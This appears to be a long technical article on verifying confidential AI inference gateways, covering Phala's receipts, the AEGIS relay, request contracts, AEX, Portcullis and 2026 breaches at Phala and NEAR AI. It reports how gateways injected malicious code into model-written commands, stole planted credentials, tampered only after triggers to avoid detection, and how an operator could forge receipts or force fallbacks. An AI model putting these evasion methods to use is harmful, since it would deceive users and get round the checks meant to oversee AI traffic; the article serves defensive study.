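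3. The app hashes the exact request it sent and compares the result with the receipt's request hash, 111d08a5. It does the same for the answer, with 07703fb4. A mismatch means that the receipt belongs to another exchange, or that something changed the text between the app and the gateway.
4. The app looks for an entry called "upstream.verified". The result must be "verified", and a second value, "required", must be true. If "required" were false, this backend would have passed, but a failure would not have stopped the request. That was the situation on Venice's route in August.
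5. The same entry gives a session number, 3681736b. The app downloads the full session record and hashes it. The session number is the hash of the record, so if the result starts differently, this is not the record that the receipt refers to.
6. The app verifies the hardware evidence in the session record and checks that it covers the backend's key. In Phala's July sample this was a TLS key whose hash began f55e21b2.
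7. The time on the receipt must fall within the session's period of validity. The sample was served at 05:47 UTC on 16 June 2026, so a session that expired at 05:40 would not do.

The third step requires the response exactly as the app received it. Many services send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it, and the hash covers the formatting around each piece as well as the text. An app that saves only the finished text can no longer verify the receipt.

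Most customers' software performs none of these checks. Ordinary AI client libraries ignore the attestation and the receipt, and reading the word "verified" in a downloaded receipt does not check its signature. Phala provides a software library for making the checks and a proxy that runs on the user's computer. The proxy verifies the gateway before it sends anything but examines receipts only after the answers arrive, so a problem that shows up only in the receipt is found too late to protect that prompt.

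*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) describes receipts similar to Phala's and proposes a standard format that identifies the model as well as the request and answer. The draft treats these receipts only as evidence, because a receipt establishes nothing about an enclave until someone has checked the attestation behind it.

### What depends on the gateway's code

When all seven steps succeed, the app has verified for itself that it was connected to an attested gateway and that the backend's key belongs to an attested machine. Its only evidence that the gateway sent the contract to that machine is the gateway's signature. Phala acknowledges this, describing an entry in the receipt as an assertion by the attested gateway.

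A dishonest gateway could exploit the missing link by verifying backend A properly and saving a genuine session record, then sending the contract to the ordinary server C and signing a receipt that names A's session. Every check in the list would pass. Such a gateway would be another attested forwarding program, except that it also issues receipts. A signature from the backend on the same request would be much harder to get around, and NEAR AI's model machines already produce one. Phala's receipt has an entry for the hash of the request as the gateway forwarded it, so a client with both signatures could in principle match them.

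Without the second signature, the client has to know that the gateway runs code that reviewers have read. Phala says a successful audit establishes this only if the client has a list of permitted releases from an independent source. The gateway's attestation includes a source version, but the program supplies that label itself, so the client cannot rely on it alone. If the gateway compiles its code with an unmeasured cache, as Bednar found in August, even a correct list leaves some doubt about what is running.

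Some of the gateway's behavior depends on settings that the operator can change, so reading its source is not enough. Dstack-TEE documents an administrator command that replaces the list of backends while the gateway is running. If verification is required, a new backend must still pass it, so the operator cannot simply add server C. But the checks are only as strict as the gateway's rules for that provider, and a rule may accept any genuine enclave, as one did in NEAR AI's gateway.

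An operator may also add middleware, its own program for handling login, billing or the choice of backend. The middleware receives the prompt in plain text after the gateway has decrypted it, so it has to run inside the same attested deployment, and reviewers have to read its code too. The receipt can include a hash of the request after the middleware has handled it, which would show whether the middleware had changed the request but not whether it had kept a copy.

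Those before-and-after hashes will differ even when nothing is wrong, because the gateway removes its own fields, such as "aci_verified", before it forwards a request. To rule out an added instruction, a client has to work out what the forwarded request should have looked like, hash that, and compare the result with the "after" hash.

The evidence about the backend also varies. Phala's gateway sends requests to several companies, and Phala's *Trust Boundary* explains that some checks cover the machine that runs the model, while others cover only a router or broker in front of it, so that the "verified" backend is just another forwarder. The session record therefore splits the result into separate claims, marks each as asserted, refuted or unknown, and shows whether it comes from the hardware, the gateway's verifier, or only the provider or operator.

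| Claim about the backend | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| It runs in an enclave | The enclave may hold a router or broker and not the model |
| Its firmware is up to date | The gateway can accept a backend even when this is refuted |
| Its serving software is known to be good | Depends on which measurements the verifier accepts |
| Its GPU passed attestation | The GPU may not be linked to the enclave that received the prompt |
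| Its model weights have a known origin | Phala does not generally prove this |

The claims disclose gaps in verification, but customers have to decide which gaps to accept. A law firm that requires only "verified" could accept a backend with outdated firmware and unknown weights, even though the session record would list both. If the firm instead required proof of the weights, it would probably have few or no backends to choose from. Tinfoil's machines would still have their weights check when Phala's gateway uses them, but the firm would have to confirm that the session's evidence covers that check.

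Receipts are also temporary. Dstack-TEE describes a gateway that keeps them in memory for a limited time, with no public log. Phala returns a receipt only to the API key that made the request. For a resold request, that key presumably belongs to Venice, so a Venice customer would have to get the receipt through Venice. Venice cannot forge the receipt but could fail to pass it on. A firm that may have to show a client next year where a contract was sent should save the receipt, the full session record, the gateway's attestation, and the exact bytes of the request and the answer on the day of the request.

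## AEGIS: a gateway whose permitted destinations are fixed in its measured code

Most gateways that sell access to several AI providers run on ordinary servers and read every request in plain text. Phala runs its gateway in an enclave, but the operator can still replace the list of backends while the gateway is running. In June 2026, Xie and colleagues proposed AEGIS, a gateway whose permitted destinations are part of the measured code. Adding a destination changes the measurement, and a client that has pinned the old measurement will not send the gateway any requests.

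AEGIS is a research prototype for customers who want to reach ordinary providers, such as OpenAI and Google, through a gateway they don't trust. The providers don't need enclaves and don't have to change anything.

### What gateways did with the text they could read

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid gateways, bought from sellers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify, and 400 free ones from public communities. One paid gateway and eight free ones inserted malicious code into the commands that a model had written for the user's software to run. The researchers also planted credentials in their own traffic as bait. Seventeen gateways touched the Amazon cloud credentials, and one emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet.

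Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that two gateways used triggers to avoid detection. In one case, tampering began only after 50 requests, and in another it affected only sessions that ran commands without asking the user.

The company that sells access may not be the one that tampers, because a request can pass through several gateways and the customer sees only the first. Liu and colleagues set up badly secured decoy gateways, and strangers sent about 2 billion tokens through them. The traffic included 440 coding sessions, 401 of which were already running commands without approval.

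In a later test, *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 20 paid gateways for code and setup instructions and confirmed no injection in 3,332 responses. This is compatible with the earlier result, because if one paid gateway in 28 injects code, as in that sample, a random group of 20 would include no injecting gateway about 48% of the time. Wu and colleagues also sent standalone requests, which may not set off a trigger that requires a long session or a credential. They did find that four gateways returned tool calls that the request had forbidden, and that five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service counted for the same request.

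Customers can block risky commands, flag unusual ones or keep logs, but Xie and colleagues note that a gateway can evade these defenses because the client sees only what the gateway delivers. Providers could sign their answers, but neither customers nor gateway operators can make them do so. AEGIS instead prevents the gateway operator from accessing the text.

### A small relay inside, the rest of the gateway outside

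AEGIS divides the gateway into two programs. The first, the relay, runs in an AWS Nitro Enclave, which can reach the outside world only through its host machine. The relay decrypts the client's connection, copies the request to the provider and copies the answer back. The second program runs on the host, which the operator fully controls, and handles login, the choice of account, stored credentials and billing. A separate program, the sidecar, runs on the user's computer and checks the enclave.

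When the lawyer's request arrives, the relay queries the host for the account to use. The host returns a few names and a provider credential. After the answer has gone back to the lawyer, the relay reports how many tokens the request used.

| Where the data goes | What crosses | What never crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Sidecar to relay | The request, once the check has succeeded | Any readable text before that |
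| Relay to host, asking for an account | The customer's gateway credential; labels for the model, platform and session; accounts that have just failed | The text; any destination |
| Host to relay, in reply | Names of a provider, a policy and an account; a billing label; a provider credential | A network address or path; instructions to change the text |
| Relay to provider | The unchanged request, the provider credential and approved headers | The customer's gateway credential; a destination the host made up |
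| Relay to host, afterwards | Token counts, status and timing | The prompt, the answer or anything from a tool |

The relay and the host exchange 18 fields. The relay uses the policy name to look up a hostname and path in a list inside the measured code. If the host puts a network address in the policy name field, the relay finds no matching entry and rejects the request. The credential can be any string, but the relay only attaches it to the request and never uses it to choose where to connect. In the earlier example, a gateway sent 300 of 1,000 requests to a cheap server. An AEGIS host cannot name that server, so those 300 attempts would produce errors.

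The host still carries the enclave's network traffic and could deliver the relay's packets to the cheap server, but the relay sends no text unless the server presents a certificate for the provider's hostname. The relay accepts a certificate from any public certificate authority, so an attacker who compromised one of those authorities could impersonate the provider. Pinning the provider's key would prevent this, but whenever the provider changed its key, requests would fail until the operator released a new image.

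### Destination authority and faithful relay

Xie and colleagues define what the host must not be able to do in terms of probabilities. Let Δ be the set of destinations in the measured code, each a provider's hostname and path, and let *b* be the text of a request. Destination authority means that

Pr[*b* reaches some *d* ∉ Δ in plain text] ≤ negl(λ)

Whatever the host tries, the chance that readable text reaches a destination outside the list is negligible. The security parameter λ sets the strength of the cryptography, and negl(λ) shrinks faster than any power of 1/λ as λ grows. For scale, the chance of guessing a 128-bit key on the first try is about 3 in 10^39.

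For faithful relay, let *b′* be the text the provider receives, *r* the provider's answer and *r′* the answer the client accepts. The definition requires that

Pr[*b′* ≠ *b* or *r′* ≠ *r*] ≤ negl(λ)

The provider receives the client's request unchanged, and the client accepts only the provider's unaltered response. The host can still make a request fail or cut off a streamed answer, but a cut-off answer will lack its end marker, so the client will treat it as incomplete.

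The proof of destination authority shows that the host would have to do one of two difficult things, which gives the bound

Adv(destination) ≤ Adv(execution) + Adv(provider connection)

Each Adv is an attacker's chance of success. The first term on the right is the chance of making the enclave depart from its program, and the second is the chance of breaking the secure connection to the provider. The bound for faithful relay has a third term, the chance of breaking the connection between client and enclave.

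Both proofs assume that the program looks up every destination in Δ and copies the text unchanged. Someone has to confirm this by reading the source code, as with any attested program that forwards requests. Xie and colleagues also tested the relay on inputs that a message-rewriting program would be likely to alter, such as images, tool calls and unusual fields, and every byte came through unchanged. They checked the order of the protocol's steps with ProVerif, which searches a simplified model of the protocol for attacks. When they removed the fixed-list lookup from the model, the proofs of destination authority and secrecy failed.

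### Audit, reproduce, pin, attest

The operator begins by publishing the relay's source code with a signed manifest, which identifies the source, the build instructions and the resulting measurement. The manifest also goes into a public transparency log. A client then goes through four steps, the first three once per release:

1. **Audit.** The user, or the user's coding agent, reads the source code. The client checks the operator's signature and the log's proofs.
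2. **Reproduce.** The client rebuilds the image and compares its measurement with the manifest.
3. **Pin.** The client stores this measurement.
4. **Attest.** At the start of each session, the sidecar checks a fresh attestation bound to the connection's certificate (the attested TLS described earlier) and confirms that the enclave is not in debugging mode.

The sidecar sends the request and the customer's gateway credential only after every check has passed. For the rest of the session, it accepts only the certificate it has checked. If the enclave restarts with a new certificate, the sidecar starts again from step 4.

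A client that doesn't want to rebuild the image can accept a measurement signed by someone it trusts and rely on that person's audit. Changes to login or billing don't affect the measurement, so they don't require a new audit. Adding a destination changes the measurement and does require one, which makes AEGIS awkward for a gateway that adds providers every week.

Xie and colleagues criticize other attested gateways for letting clients verify only after sending the request. That criticism no longer fits OpenGradient, one of their main examples. OpenGradient's *Private LLM Inference* describes a mode in which the client encrypts each request to an enclave's key before sending it. The client gets the key from a public on-chain registry that checked the enclave's attestation when admitting it. The client therefore relies on the registry, and on the people who approve measurements there, for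 a check that the AEGIS sidecar makes itself.

The two designs also handle streamed answers differently. A coding tool may run a command from the start of an answer before the rest arrives, and a signature over the whole answer would come too late to stop it. In AEGIS, each piece arrives over the verified connection, so the tool can use it immediately. OpenGradient's Python library holds the stream back until it has verified the final signature. The user waits longer but gets a signed receipt, which AEGIS does not issue.

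### Attacks, delays and planted errors

Xie and colleagues ran four attacks against an ordinary gateway and against AEGIS: rewriting a command, replacing a software package with a malicious one that has a similar name, tampering only after a trigger, and scanning traffic for secrets. All four succeeded on the ordinary gateway and failed on AEGIS. Their success on the ordinary gateway is unsurprising, since a program that holds the text can change it. They fail on AEGIS because the host never has the text.

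The tests in which the host misused its remaining powers are more informative. The relay rejected unknown provider and policy names. When an upstream server tried to redirect it to another address, the relay passed the redirect back to the client instead of following it. It sent the request unchanged even when the host's label named a different model than the request did. The relay retries a failed request only if the client has received none of the answer, so it cannot join parts of two answers.

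For a small request, the relay added a median of 5.7 milliseconds, compared with 3.7 for the same code outside an enclave, so the enclave accounts for about 2 milliseconds. Large requests take longer because every byte has to cross into and out of the enclave. The delay reached 52 milliseconds for 1 megabyte and 183 for 4 megabytes. Opening a verified session took another 12 milliseconds. These delays are small next to a model call of about a second. The researchers measured them against a local test server, using an image with a different measurement from the one in the security tests. Through the real image, all 100 requests to each of three providers succeeded.

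The relay has 851 lines of code, few enough for one person to read. By a broader count, AEGIS has 1,236 lines and OpenGradient's gateway has 10,434, partly because it also chooses providers and handles payments inside the enclave. Both figures leave out the shared enclave toolkit, the base image and the compiler, which somebody else has to audit.

To test whether a customer could have an AI do the audit, the researchers planted ten errors in a small version of the code. Anthropic's Claude Code found all ten and OpenAI's Codex found eight, and neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. Codex missed a mismatch between a destination's hostname and its path, and a change that let the host control the model named in the request. Both are among the most important errors to catch when verifying which backend answered. Ten errors is also a small sample, and an auditor that catches each error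 74% of the time would still find all ten in about one trial in twenty. A dishonest operator would hide an error more carefully than a researcher running a test, and Xie and colleagues don't treat the result as proof that an audit would be complete.

### What the host still decides

The host chooses which entry on the list to use. With three entries, it has at most log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits of choice per request. Suppose the lawyer's app requests a Google model and the host replies with the policy name for OpenAI. The relay will accept it, because OpenAI is on the list. OpenAI would probably reject the request, since the two companies use different formats and the relay doesn't convert between them, but OpenAI would already have received the contract. Neither definition rules this out. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* addresses this gap by attaching the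 permitted routes to each request, which also allows routes to change after the code has been measured.

The host also picks the provider account, which the operator owns, and this may give the operator another way to read the text. According to OpenAI's documentation, as quoted in a thread on its developer forum called *Data retention for model response*, OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default and shows them in the account's dashboard. AEGIS supports the interface this applies to. An operator could then read the lawyer's conversation in its own OpenAI dashboard without attacking the enclave. Xie and colleagues don't include this in their list of what the host can learn.

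The client can probably prevent it. According to a reply in the forum thread *Does store*, requests with the "store" setting turned off do not appear in these logs. That setting is part of the request, which the relay forwards unchanged, so the host cannot turn it back on.

Billing also stays on the host. The extra input tokens that Wu and colleagues found could have come from hidden text that a gateway added to the prompt, which AEGIS rules out, or from false accounting, which it does not. However, the client receives the provider's exact answer, including any token count, and can compare that count with the bill.

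The design does not hide the size and timing of encrypted traffic. An observer can work out the length of each token in a streamed answer from the size of its encrypted pieces, then reconstruct some of the text. The operator is especially well placed to do this because it can practice on its own conversations. Padding the pieces to a standard size inside the measured code would help, and the operator could not switch the padding off, but the prototype does not pad them.

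Xie and colleagues exclude physical attacks and attacks that exploit the processor's internal behavior. Excluding physical attacks is easier to accept because the people with physical access to a Nitro machine work for Amazon, not for the gateway's operator. But Amazon also signs the attestations, so the customer has to trust it both to leave the hardware alone and to sign honestly.

### After the request reaches the provider

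AEGIS establishes that a request went to an address on the list and that the answer came from that address, but not what the provider ran.

OpenRouter, one of the three providers in the tests, is itself a gateway. By default, it sends each request to another company according to price, speed and reliability. A customer can list preferred companies in the request and turn off fallback, and the AEGIS host cannot change those settings. But the customer still depends on OpenRouter to follow them, because AEGIS's fixed list of destinations doesn't restrict where OpenRouter sends the request next.

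Two other designs also verify the gateway but trust the provider. *TrustedARI* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the client and the gateway set up the provider's TLS connection together, without an enclave. Each holds part of the key for sending, so neither can write a request alone. The client checks the provider's certificate itself, and only the client can read the answer. Preparing a request this way takes an extra 0.19 seconds. However, Li and colleagues assume that the gateway follows the protocol, although it may choose its inputs selfishly. Xie and colleagues assume instead that the operator can run any code on the host.

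*VeriRouter* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses gateways that choose the model for the customer. The gateway produces a zero-knowledge proof that it chose a model its rules allowed and added only approved text. The client can check this proof without seeing the private data behind it. The proof adds about 4 seconds to each turn of a conversation, or 0.11 seconds if the conversation keeps the same model. The gateway still reads the text. The provider must also sign each request and answer, which AEGIS was designed to avoid. The signature would show which model the provider said it had used, but *VeriRouter* assumes that the provider is telling the truth.

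A provider that secretly used a compressed model for 300 of 1,000 requests would therefore go undetected in all three designs. Xie and colleagues suggest a partial remedy when the next machine is another attested gateway. The AEGIS relay could require that machine's attestation, accept only measurements on the relay's list, and pass along text that the relay could no longer read. The prototype does not do this yet, and the last gateway in such a chain would still have to trust any provider that does not attest its machines.

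## Request contracts: proving which route and which fallback were used

AEGIS fixes its destinations in the measured code, so adding a provider requires a new measurement and another audit. This would be impractical for a commercial gateway, whose providers, prices and fallback rules change much more often than its code. If the gateway loads those rules after the hardware has measured its program, the measurement identifies the program that chose a route but can't show which routes a given request was allowed to take.

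*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, which Fei Wang and Zebai Tian first published in June 2026, keeps the program fixed and puts the changeable rules in a contract that the client supplies for each request. The attested program enforces the contract and then signs a record of what it did.

### What customers learn about a fallback today

Many gateways offer fallback as a convenience. According to OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks*, if a customer lists a backup model, any error triggers it by default, including an outage, a rate limit, a prompt that is too long, or a moderation flag. If one provider's filter refuses the lawyer's contract, the gateway may then send the same text to another company. OpenRouter charges for the model that answered and names it in a response field. Cloudflare's gateway adds a header with a step number, 0 for the first choice and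 1 for the backup.

In both cases the customer has to trust the gateway's report. A gateway that earns more from the backup could skip the first choice and report a failure that never happened, or use the backup and report step 0.

### Routes and contracts

Wang and Tian define a route as one concrete way to reach a model:

*r* = (*p*, *m*, *α*, *e*)

Here *p* is the provider, *m* is the model's identifier, *α* names the account that pays, and *e* restricts the network address by protocol, host, port and the start of the path. The account name identifies a credential without containing it. A contract is

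*C* = (*R*₀, *R*, *F*, *k*, *h*)

- *R* is the set of routes the request may use.
- *R*₀ is the set of routes it may start from.
- *F* lists the permitted fallbacks. Each entry gives a route, the route that may follow it, and the failures that permit the move.
- *k* is the maximum number of attempts.
- *h* is the hash of a price list that the client has accepted.

The operator signs a service policy in the same form. For each request, the attested program intersects the two and keeps only what both allow. Suppose the lawyer's firm has approved providers A and B, and the gateway also offers C:

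| | Operator's policy | Lawyer's contract | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes | A, B, C | A, B | A, B |
| Starting routes | A, B | A | A |
| Fallback from A to B | After a timeout or rate limit | After a timeout or server error | After a timeout |
| Fallback from A to C | After a timeout | Never | Never |
| Attempts | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Hash of price list | 9c41 | 9c41 | 9c41 |

If the price hashes differ or the two sides share no starting route, the program refuses the request before contacting any provider. If they share a starting route but no fallback, the request can still run on A, but it fails if A fails. The program keeps only the steps that appear in both documents, so the operator can narrow the lawyer's permissions but not widen them.

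This closes the gap in AEGIS that let the host pick the wrong provider from the list. A contract can also name the account, and in Wang and Tian's design the account's owner can encrypt its credential directly to the attested program. The firm could therefore keep its conversations out of the operator's provider dashboard by using its own account, without showing the operator the credential.

### Five traces

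A trace lists the program's attempts and how each one ended. Wang and Tian illustrate the rules with a contract under which the program must start at A and may use B only after a retriable failure at A, such as a timeout.

| Trace | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | Accept | A is a permitted start |
| A times out, B succeeds | Accept | A timeout permits the move to B |
| B succeeds | Reject | B is not a permitted start |
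| A fails for good, B succeeds | Reject | This kind of failure does not permit the move |
| A times out, B′ succeeds | Reject | B′ has B's provider and model but a different address |

A gateway that only compared destinations with a fixed list of A and B would accept every row except the last. It would miss an operator who goes straight to B because B is more profitable. It would also miss a request sent to B after A rejected it, although the lawyer had agreed to a second provider only for outages.

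The operator can still influence the choice because it controls the network between the enclave and the providers. It can delay traffic to A until the program records a timeout, and the contract then permits the move to B. Wang and Tian acknowledge that delay can trigger a permitted fallback, though it can't create a new one. If an operator did this to 300 of 1,000 requests, the client would have 300 signed records of a timeout at A, which would look odd if A had been working normally that day. A lawyer who can't accept B under any circumstances should leave the fallback out, and then the operator can only make requests fail.

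### One request, from attestation to close-out

Wang and Tian split the gateway in two, much as AEGIS does. The business plane, on ordinary machines, handles login, quotas and the storage of records. The mediation runtime, in an enclave, handles the readable text and also chooses the route. A request goes through these steps:

1. The client downloads a signed registry of runtime versions and discards any whose measurement is not on its own list. It then checks a fresh attestation from a runtime, which covers one key for encryption and another for signing records.
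2. The client opens an encrypted channel to the runtime. The business plane forwards the traffic but cannot read it.
3. The runtime checks the operator's signature on the service policy, intersects it with the client's contract, and checks that the price list matches its hash.
4. It picks a permitted starting route, converts the request to the provider's format, and checks the provider's TLS certificate before sending anything.
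5. As the answer arrives, the runtime adds each piece to a running hash and passes it on, encrypted, straight away. The client computes the same hash over what it decrypts.
6. When the answer ends, the runtime reads the provider's token counts, works out the charge, and signs a close-out record.
7. The client verifies the record.

The running hash depends on every piece and on the order of the pieces. With the toy hash used earlier, 3*x* + 5*y* modulo 97, an answer that arrives in pieces 4, 9 and 2 takes the hash from 0 to 20, then to 8, then to 34. Swapping the first two pieces would give a final hash of 87, and dropping the last piece would leave it at 8.

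As in AEGIS, the runtime may retry only while the client has received none of the answer. If A fails partway through the answer, the request ends without a close-out record.

The record contains the whole trace, including failed attempts, along with the token counts, the charge, the running hash, and hashes of the request, the contract and the price list. In step 7 the client compares all this with its own copies:

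- The signature must come from the key in the attestation.
- The hashes must match the request and rules that the client kept, which stops the operator from passing off a record from another request.
- The trace must satisfy the intersected contract, which the client computes again for itself.
- The charge must follow from the token counts and the agreed prices.
- The running hash and the number of bytes must match what the client received.

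The client also marks the request as confirmed, so the operator cannot present the same record again as evidence of a second request.

Phala's receipts document a verified connection to a backend. With a request contract, the client also specifies in advance which routes are acceptable and in what order. OpenGradient's gateway signs a hash of the request, a hash of the answer and a timestamp, but those three values wouldn't show whether the provider that answered was the first one tried or the third.

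The lawyer can read the answer as it arrives, before the record exists. Wang and Tian advise software to wait for the record before taking any irreversible action that depends on a complete answer. The operator can withhold the record, leaving the lawyer with an answer but no confirmation of how it was produced.

The operator can also read the records it stores. They contain no prompt or answer, but the operator can test a guess at the request by hashing it and comparing the result with the recorded hash. In *VeriRouter*, Yao and colleagues prevent this by mixing a random number into the hash of the request that the model received.

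### Checking one charge

The runtime calculates the charge as

charge = [*λ*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ − *n*꜀) + *λ*꜀*n*꜀ + *λ*ₒ*n*ₒ] / 1,000,000

where *n*ᵢ is the number of input tokens, *n*꜀ is how many of those the provider had cached from an earlier request, and *n*ₒ is the number of output tokens. Each *λ* is a price per million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* lists $5 for input, $0.50 for cached input and $30 for output.

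Say the lawyer asks a second question about the same contract. The request has 20,000 input tokens, 12,000 of them cached, and the answer has 1,000. The charge is (5 × 8,000 + 0.50 × 12,000 + 30 × 1,000) / 1,000,000, or 7.6 cents. A gateway that ignored the cache discount would bill 13 cents. One that added 4,200 imaginary input tokens, the smallest excess that Wu and colleagues reported, would bill 9.7 cents. The client would reject either invoice because it accepts only an exact match with the signed charge.

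The formula has one price for each kind of token, but real prices can also depend on prompt length. OpenAI doubles the input price for GPT-5.5 when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. For 300,000 uncached input tokens, the formula gives $1.50 and OpenAI would charge $3, so a gateway that passes on OpenAI's prices would need a more detailed rule. The token counts also come from the provider, so the runtime can show that the gateway didn't inflate them, but not that the provider counted honestly.

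### What the tests covered

Wang and Tian measured speed on one Apple M4 Pro computer that ran the client, the gateway and a simulated provider. They compared their gateway with a plain one that only forwards text. With one request at a time, the protected path added 0.442 milliseconds at the 95th percentile (p95), the time within which 95% of requests finish. Its peak throughput was 10,650 requests a second, about a fifth below the plain gateway's 13,500. With 32 requests at once, the client had a verified close-out record within 0.4 milliseconds of the last piece of the answer at p95.

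Those answers arrived in eight pieces of 512 bytes. Raising the number of pieces from 1 to 128 increased the added delay from 0.336 to 2.1 milliseconds. If the trend continues, the added delay for an answer in 1,000 pieces would be about 14 milliseconds, which is small for an answer that takes seconds to generate.

The system also ran in AWS Nitro Enclaves with a real provider. All 30 streaming requests, sent to a model identified as GPT-5.5, finished with a record that the client accepted. Checking the attestation and opening the channel took about 9 milliseconds per session, and a typical answer took 3.3 seconds.

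Thirty successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%, so they show that the parts work together but not how reliable the service would be. Each live contract had only one route, so no live request fell back, and the rules that distinguish this design from a fixed list ran only against simulated providers. The speed figures also leave out the time an enclave would add, because the Mac didn't have one.

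The researchers wrote both the system and its tests, which cover 41 scenarios. In one, they deleted the failed attempt at A from a record and kept the success at B, and the client rejected the altered record. The traffic they captured from the business plane contained none of the three markers that an ordinary gateway had exposed. They also prove that a client will almost never accept a false record if the measured program follows the protocol. That program interprets contracts, converts formats and calculates bills, so it needs more review than a relay that only copies text.

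### AEX: a signature for each change along the way

A contract controls where a request goes. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) covers what happens to the request's text when several trusted companies handle it in turn. AEX does not require an enclave. It adds a signed object to an AI service's ordinary response and leaves the rest unchanged.

Suppose the lawyer's request passes through one proxy that adds the firm's standing instructions and then another that updates an outdated setting. The lawyer's app hashes its request and gets *h*₀. The first proxy signs a statement that it turned *h*₀ into *h*₁, and the second signs that it turned *h*₁ into *h*₂. The issuer of the final response signs *h*₀, *h*₂ and the hash of the answer together. The app checks every signature and confirms that the statements link its own *h*₀ to *h*₂ without a gap. If another program had altered the request in between without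 signing a statement, there would be a gap between the hashes.

The same method works for responses. The provider signs its original answer, and a filter that redacts a sentence signs the change from the old hash to the new one. The client can then tell an authorized redaction from tampering, which it can't do with an ordinary receipt when the filter runs outside the enclave. However, AEX can show the client only who changed the text, not what the first proxy added or whether the redaction was reasonable.

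A client can choose to protect only certain fields, including fields that are absent from the request. If the lawyer's request includes no tools and the app protects the tools field, a proxy cannot give the model a web search without being detected. For streamed answers, AEX uses a running hash that starts from the hash of the request, so nobody can attach a stream to a different question. A provider can sign checkpoints during the stream, but if a filter rewrites the stream, those checkpoints no longer apply and the client has to wait for the end.

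AEX has no rules about fallback, so a client that trusts both A and B will accept an answer signed by either, even if the gateway never tried A. AEX also depends on honest signers, because a company can put a valid signature on a false statement. Guan suggests running the signer in an attested enclave, which would let clients check its code. So far AEX has run on one machine with a simulated provider. All 100 benchmark requests passed, and verification typically took 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds.

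### Portcullis: hiding names from the provider

Both designs deliver the lawyer's contract to the provider in readable form. In *Portcullis*, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a gateway, running in an Intel TDX enclave, that first replaces each name, address or email with a placeholder such as "Name_1". The gateway sends the masked text to the provider and restores the original details in the answer.

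The attestation in *Portcullis* covers the gateway's code and a policy that lists what the gateway may do, such as start a container, send a masked prompt or write a log. A customer can check this policy before sending anything, but it applies to the whole gateway rather than to individual requests. The paper describes no record of which provider answered a request or whether an earlier provider had failed. If the gateway attempts an action not on the list, the customer gets an alert and decides whether to stop the deployment or ignore the alert, so the system doesn't always fail closed.

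Masking protects only the personal data that the detector finds. The best of the four detectors that Zhan and colleagues tested had a false-negative rate of 11% on a standard set of texts with personal data. On the Enron emails, a detector that could look up names in a customer database had a rate of about 1%, which is encouraging for a law firm that has a list of its clients. Masking can also remove information that the model needs. For example, the answer to a question about risky clauses may depend on which country's law applies, but the gateway would replace the country's name with "Location_1".

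Masking also causes a problem for receipts because the text that reaches the provider no longer matches the hash of what the lawyer sent. A signed statement of the change, as in AEX, would account for the difference.

### The model behind the provider's address

A close-out record shows that the runtime requested a particular model from provider A's authenticated address, but not which model the provider ran. If provider A does not attest its own machines, it could still swap the model unnoticed, as it could behind AEGIS, AEX or Portcullis.

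Providers could at least sign what they claim to have run, as *VeriRouter* requires. Signing took a provider less than 4 milliseconds on average in tests by Yao and colleagues. *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) proposes a standard format in which a provider signs its identity and the model's identifier onto a response. The signed claim could still be false, but a customer who later proved a substitution could use the signature as evidence of what the provider had claimed.

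Statistical tests offer some independent evidence. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) send 250 very simple requests, such as to pick a number or a color. Different models tend to give different answers, so the test compares the pattern of answers with that of an endpoint the auditor trusts. For four models they priced, an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. Unlike API-TAIL, the test does not need the model's weights, so it works on closed models. However, a provider could recognize the unusual requests and send them to the genuine model, and a hidden system prompt can make the right model fail the test.

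A contract would make such a test more informative. Without one, a bad result could be the fault of the gateway or any provider it uses. If each test request comes with a close-out record that names A, the client can rule out that the gateway diverted the request and raise the problem with A.

The test still needs a trusted endpoint for comparison, which for a closed model is normally the developer's own service. If the developer is also the provider under suspicion, the auditor can only compare today's answers with a pattern saved earlier. A difference would show that something changed, but not which of the two versions was the advertised model.

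## Breaches at Phala and NEAR AI in 2026: failures around and inside the enclave

A request contract can restrict a prompt to providers the customer trusts, but it doesn't help if somebody breaks into one of them. In 2026 intruders broke into two companies that sell confidential inference, Phala (twice) and NEAR AI. None of the published accounts describes an attack on the enclave hardware. The intruders at Phala got in through a management interface and a monitoring dashboard, both outside the enclave. At NEAR AI the weakness was in the attested software.

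### A management interface that changed other customers' machines

Customers who rent confidential VMs from Phala to run their own programs manage them through the Phala Cloud API. Somebody used a flaw in this API to change other people's VMs. Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) dates the earliest activity the company could confirm to 22:26 UTC on 31 May 2026. Phala found and fixed the flaw a little over 17 hours later.

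The attacker added a script that ran inside the affected VMs as they started. Customers supply passwords and keys to a VM as encrypted settings, which the VM decrypts after it boots. Phala warned that the script may have read these secrets once they were decrypted. The encryption hides them from the host machine but not from a script running inside the VM.

Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026), published on 6 June, said the company had undone every unauthorized change and banned the accounts involved. The company had already told customers to replace the affected VMs and change all their secrets, since a copied password still works after a machine's settings are restored. These secrets included credentials for Amazon's software registry, from which some VMs fetch their programs. If such a credential allowed write access, its holder could have replaced a program that a VM would load later, unless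 the VM's deployment file specified the program's hash.

Attestation could have exposed the change. Bednar found in August that the attestation of Phala's gateway covers its start-up script. If the same was true of customers' VMs in May, the new script changed their measurements, and any client that had pinned the old measurement would have refused to connect. But a client that checked only once a day could have missed the episode. Refusing to connect would have protected only the client's own data, because the VM decrypts its secrets when it starts, whether or not a client connects.

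The VM therefore has to pass a check by a key management service before it gets the keys to decrypt the secrets. Phala offers two versions of this service, and only VMs that used the off-chain version were affected. In the on-chain version, a contract on a public blockchain lists the deployment files whose VMs may receive keys. Phala did not explain in its notice why VMs that used this version were unaffected. The likely reason is that the attacker could change a VM's settings through the API but could not change the list on the blockchain. A VM with the added script would then have started without access to its secrets.

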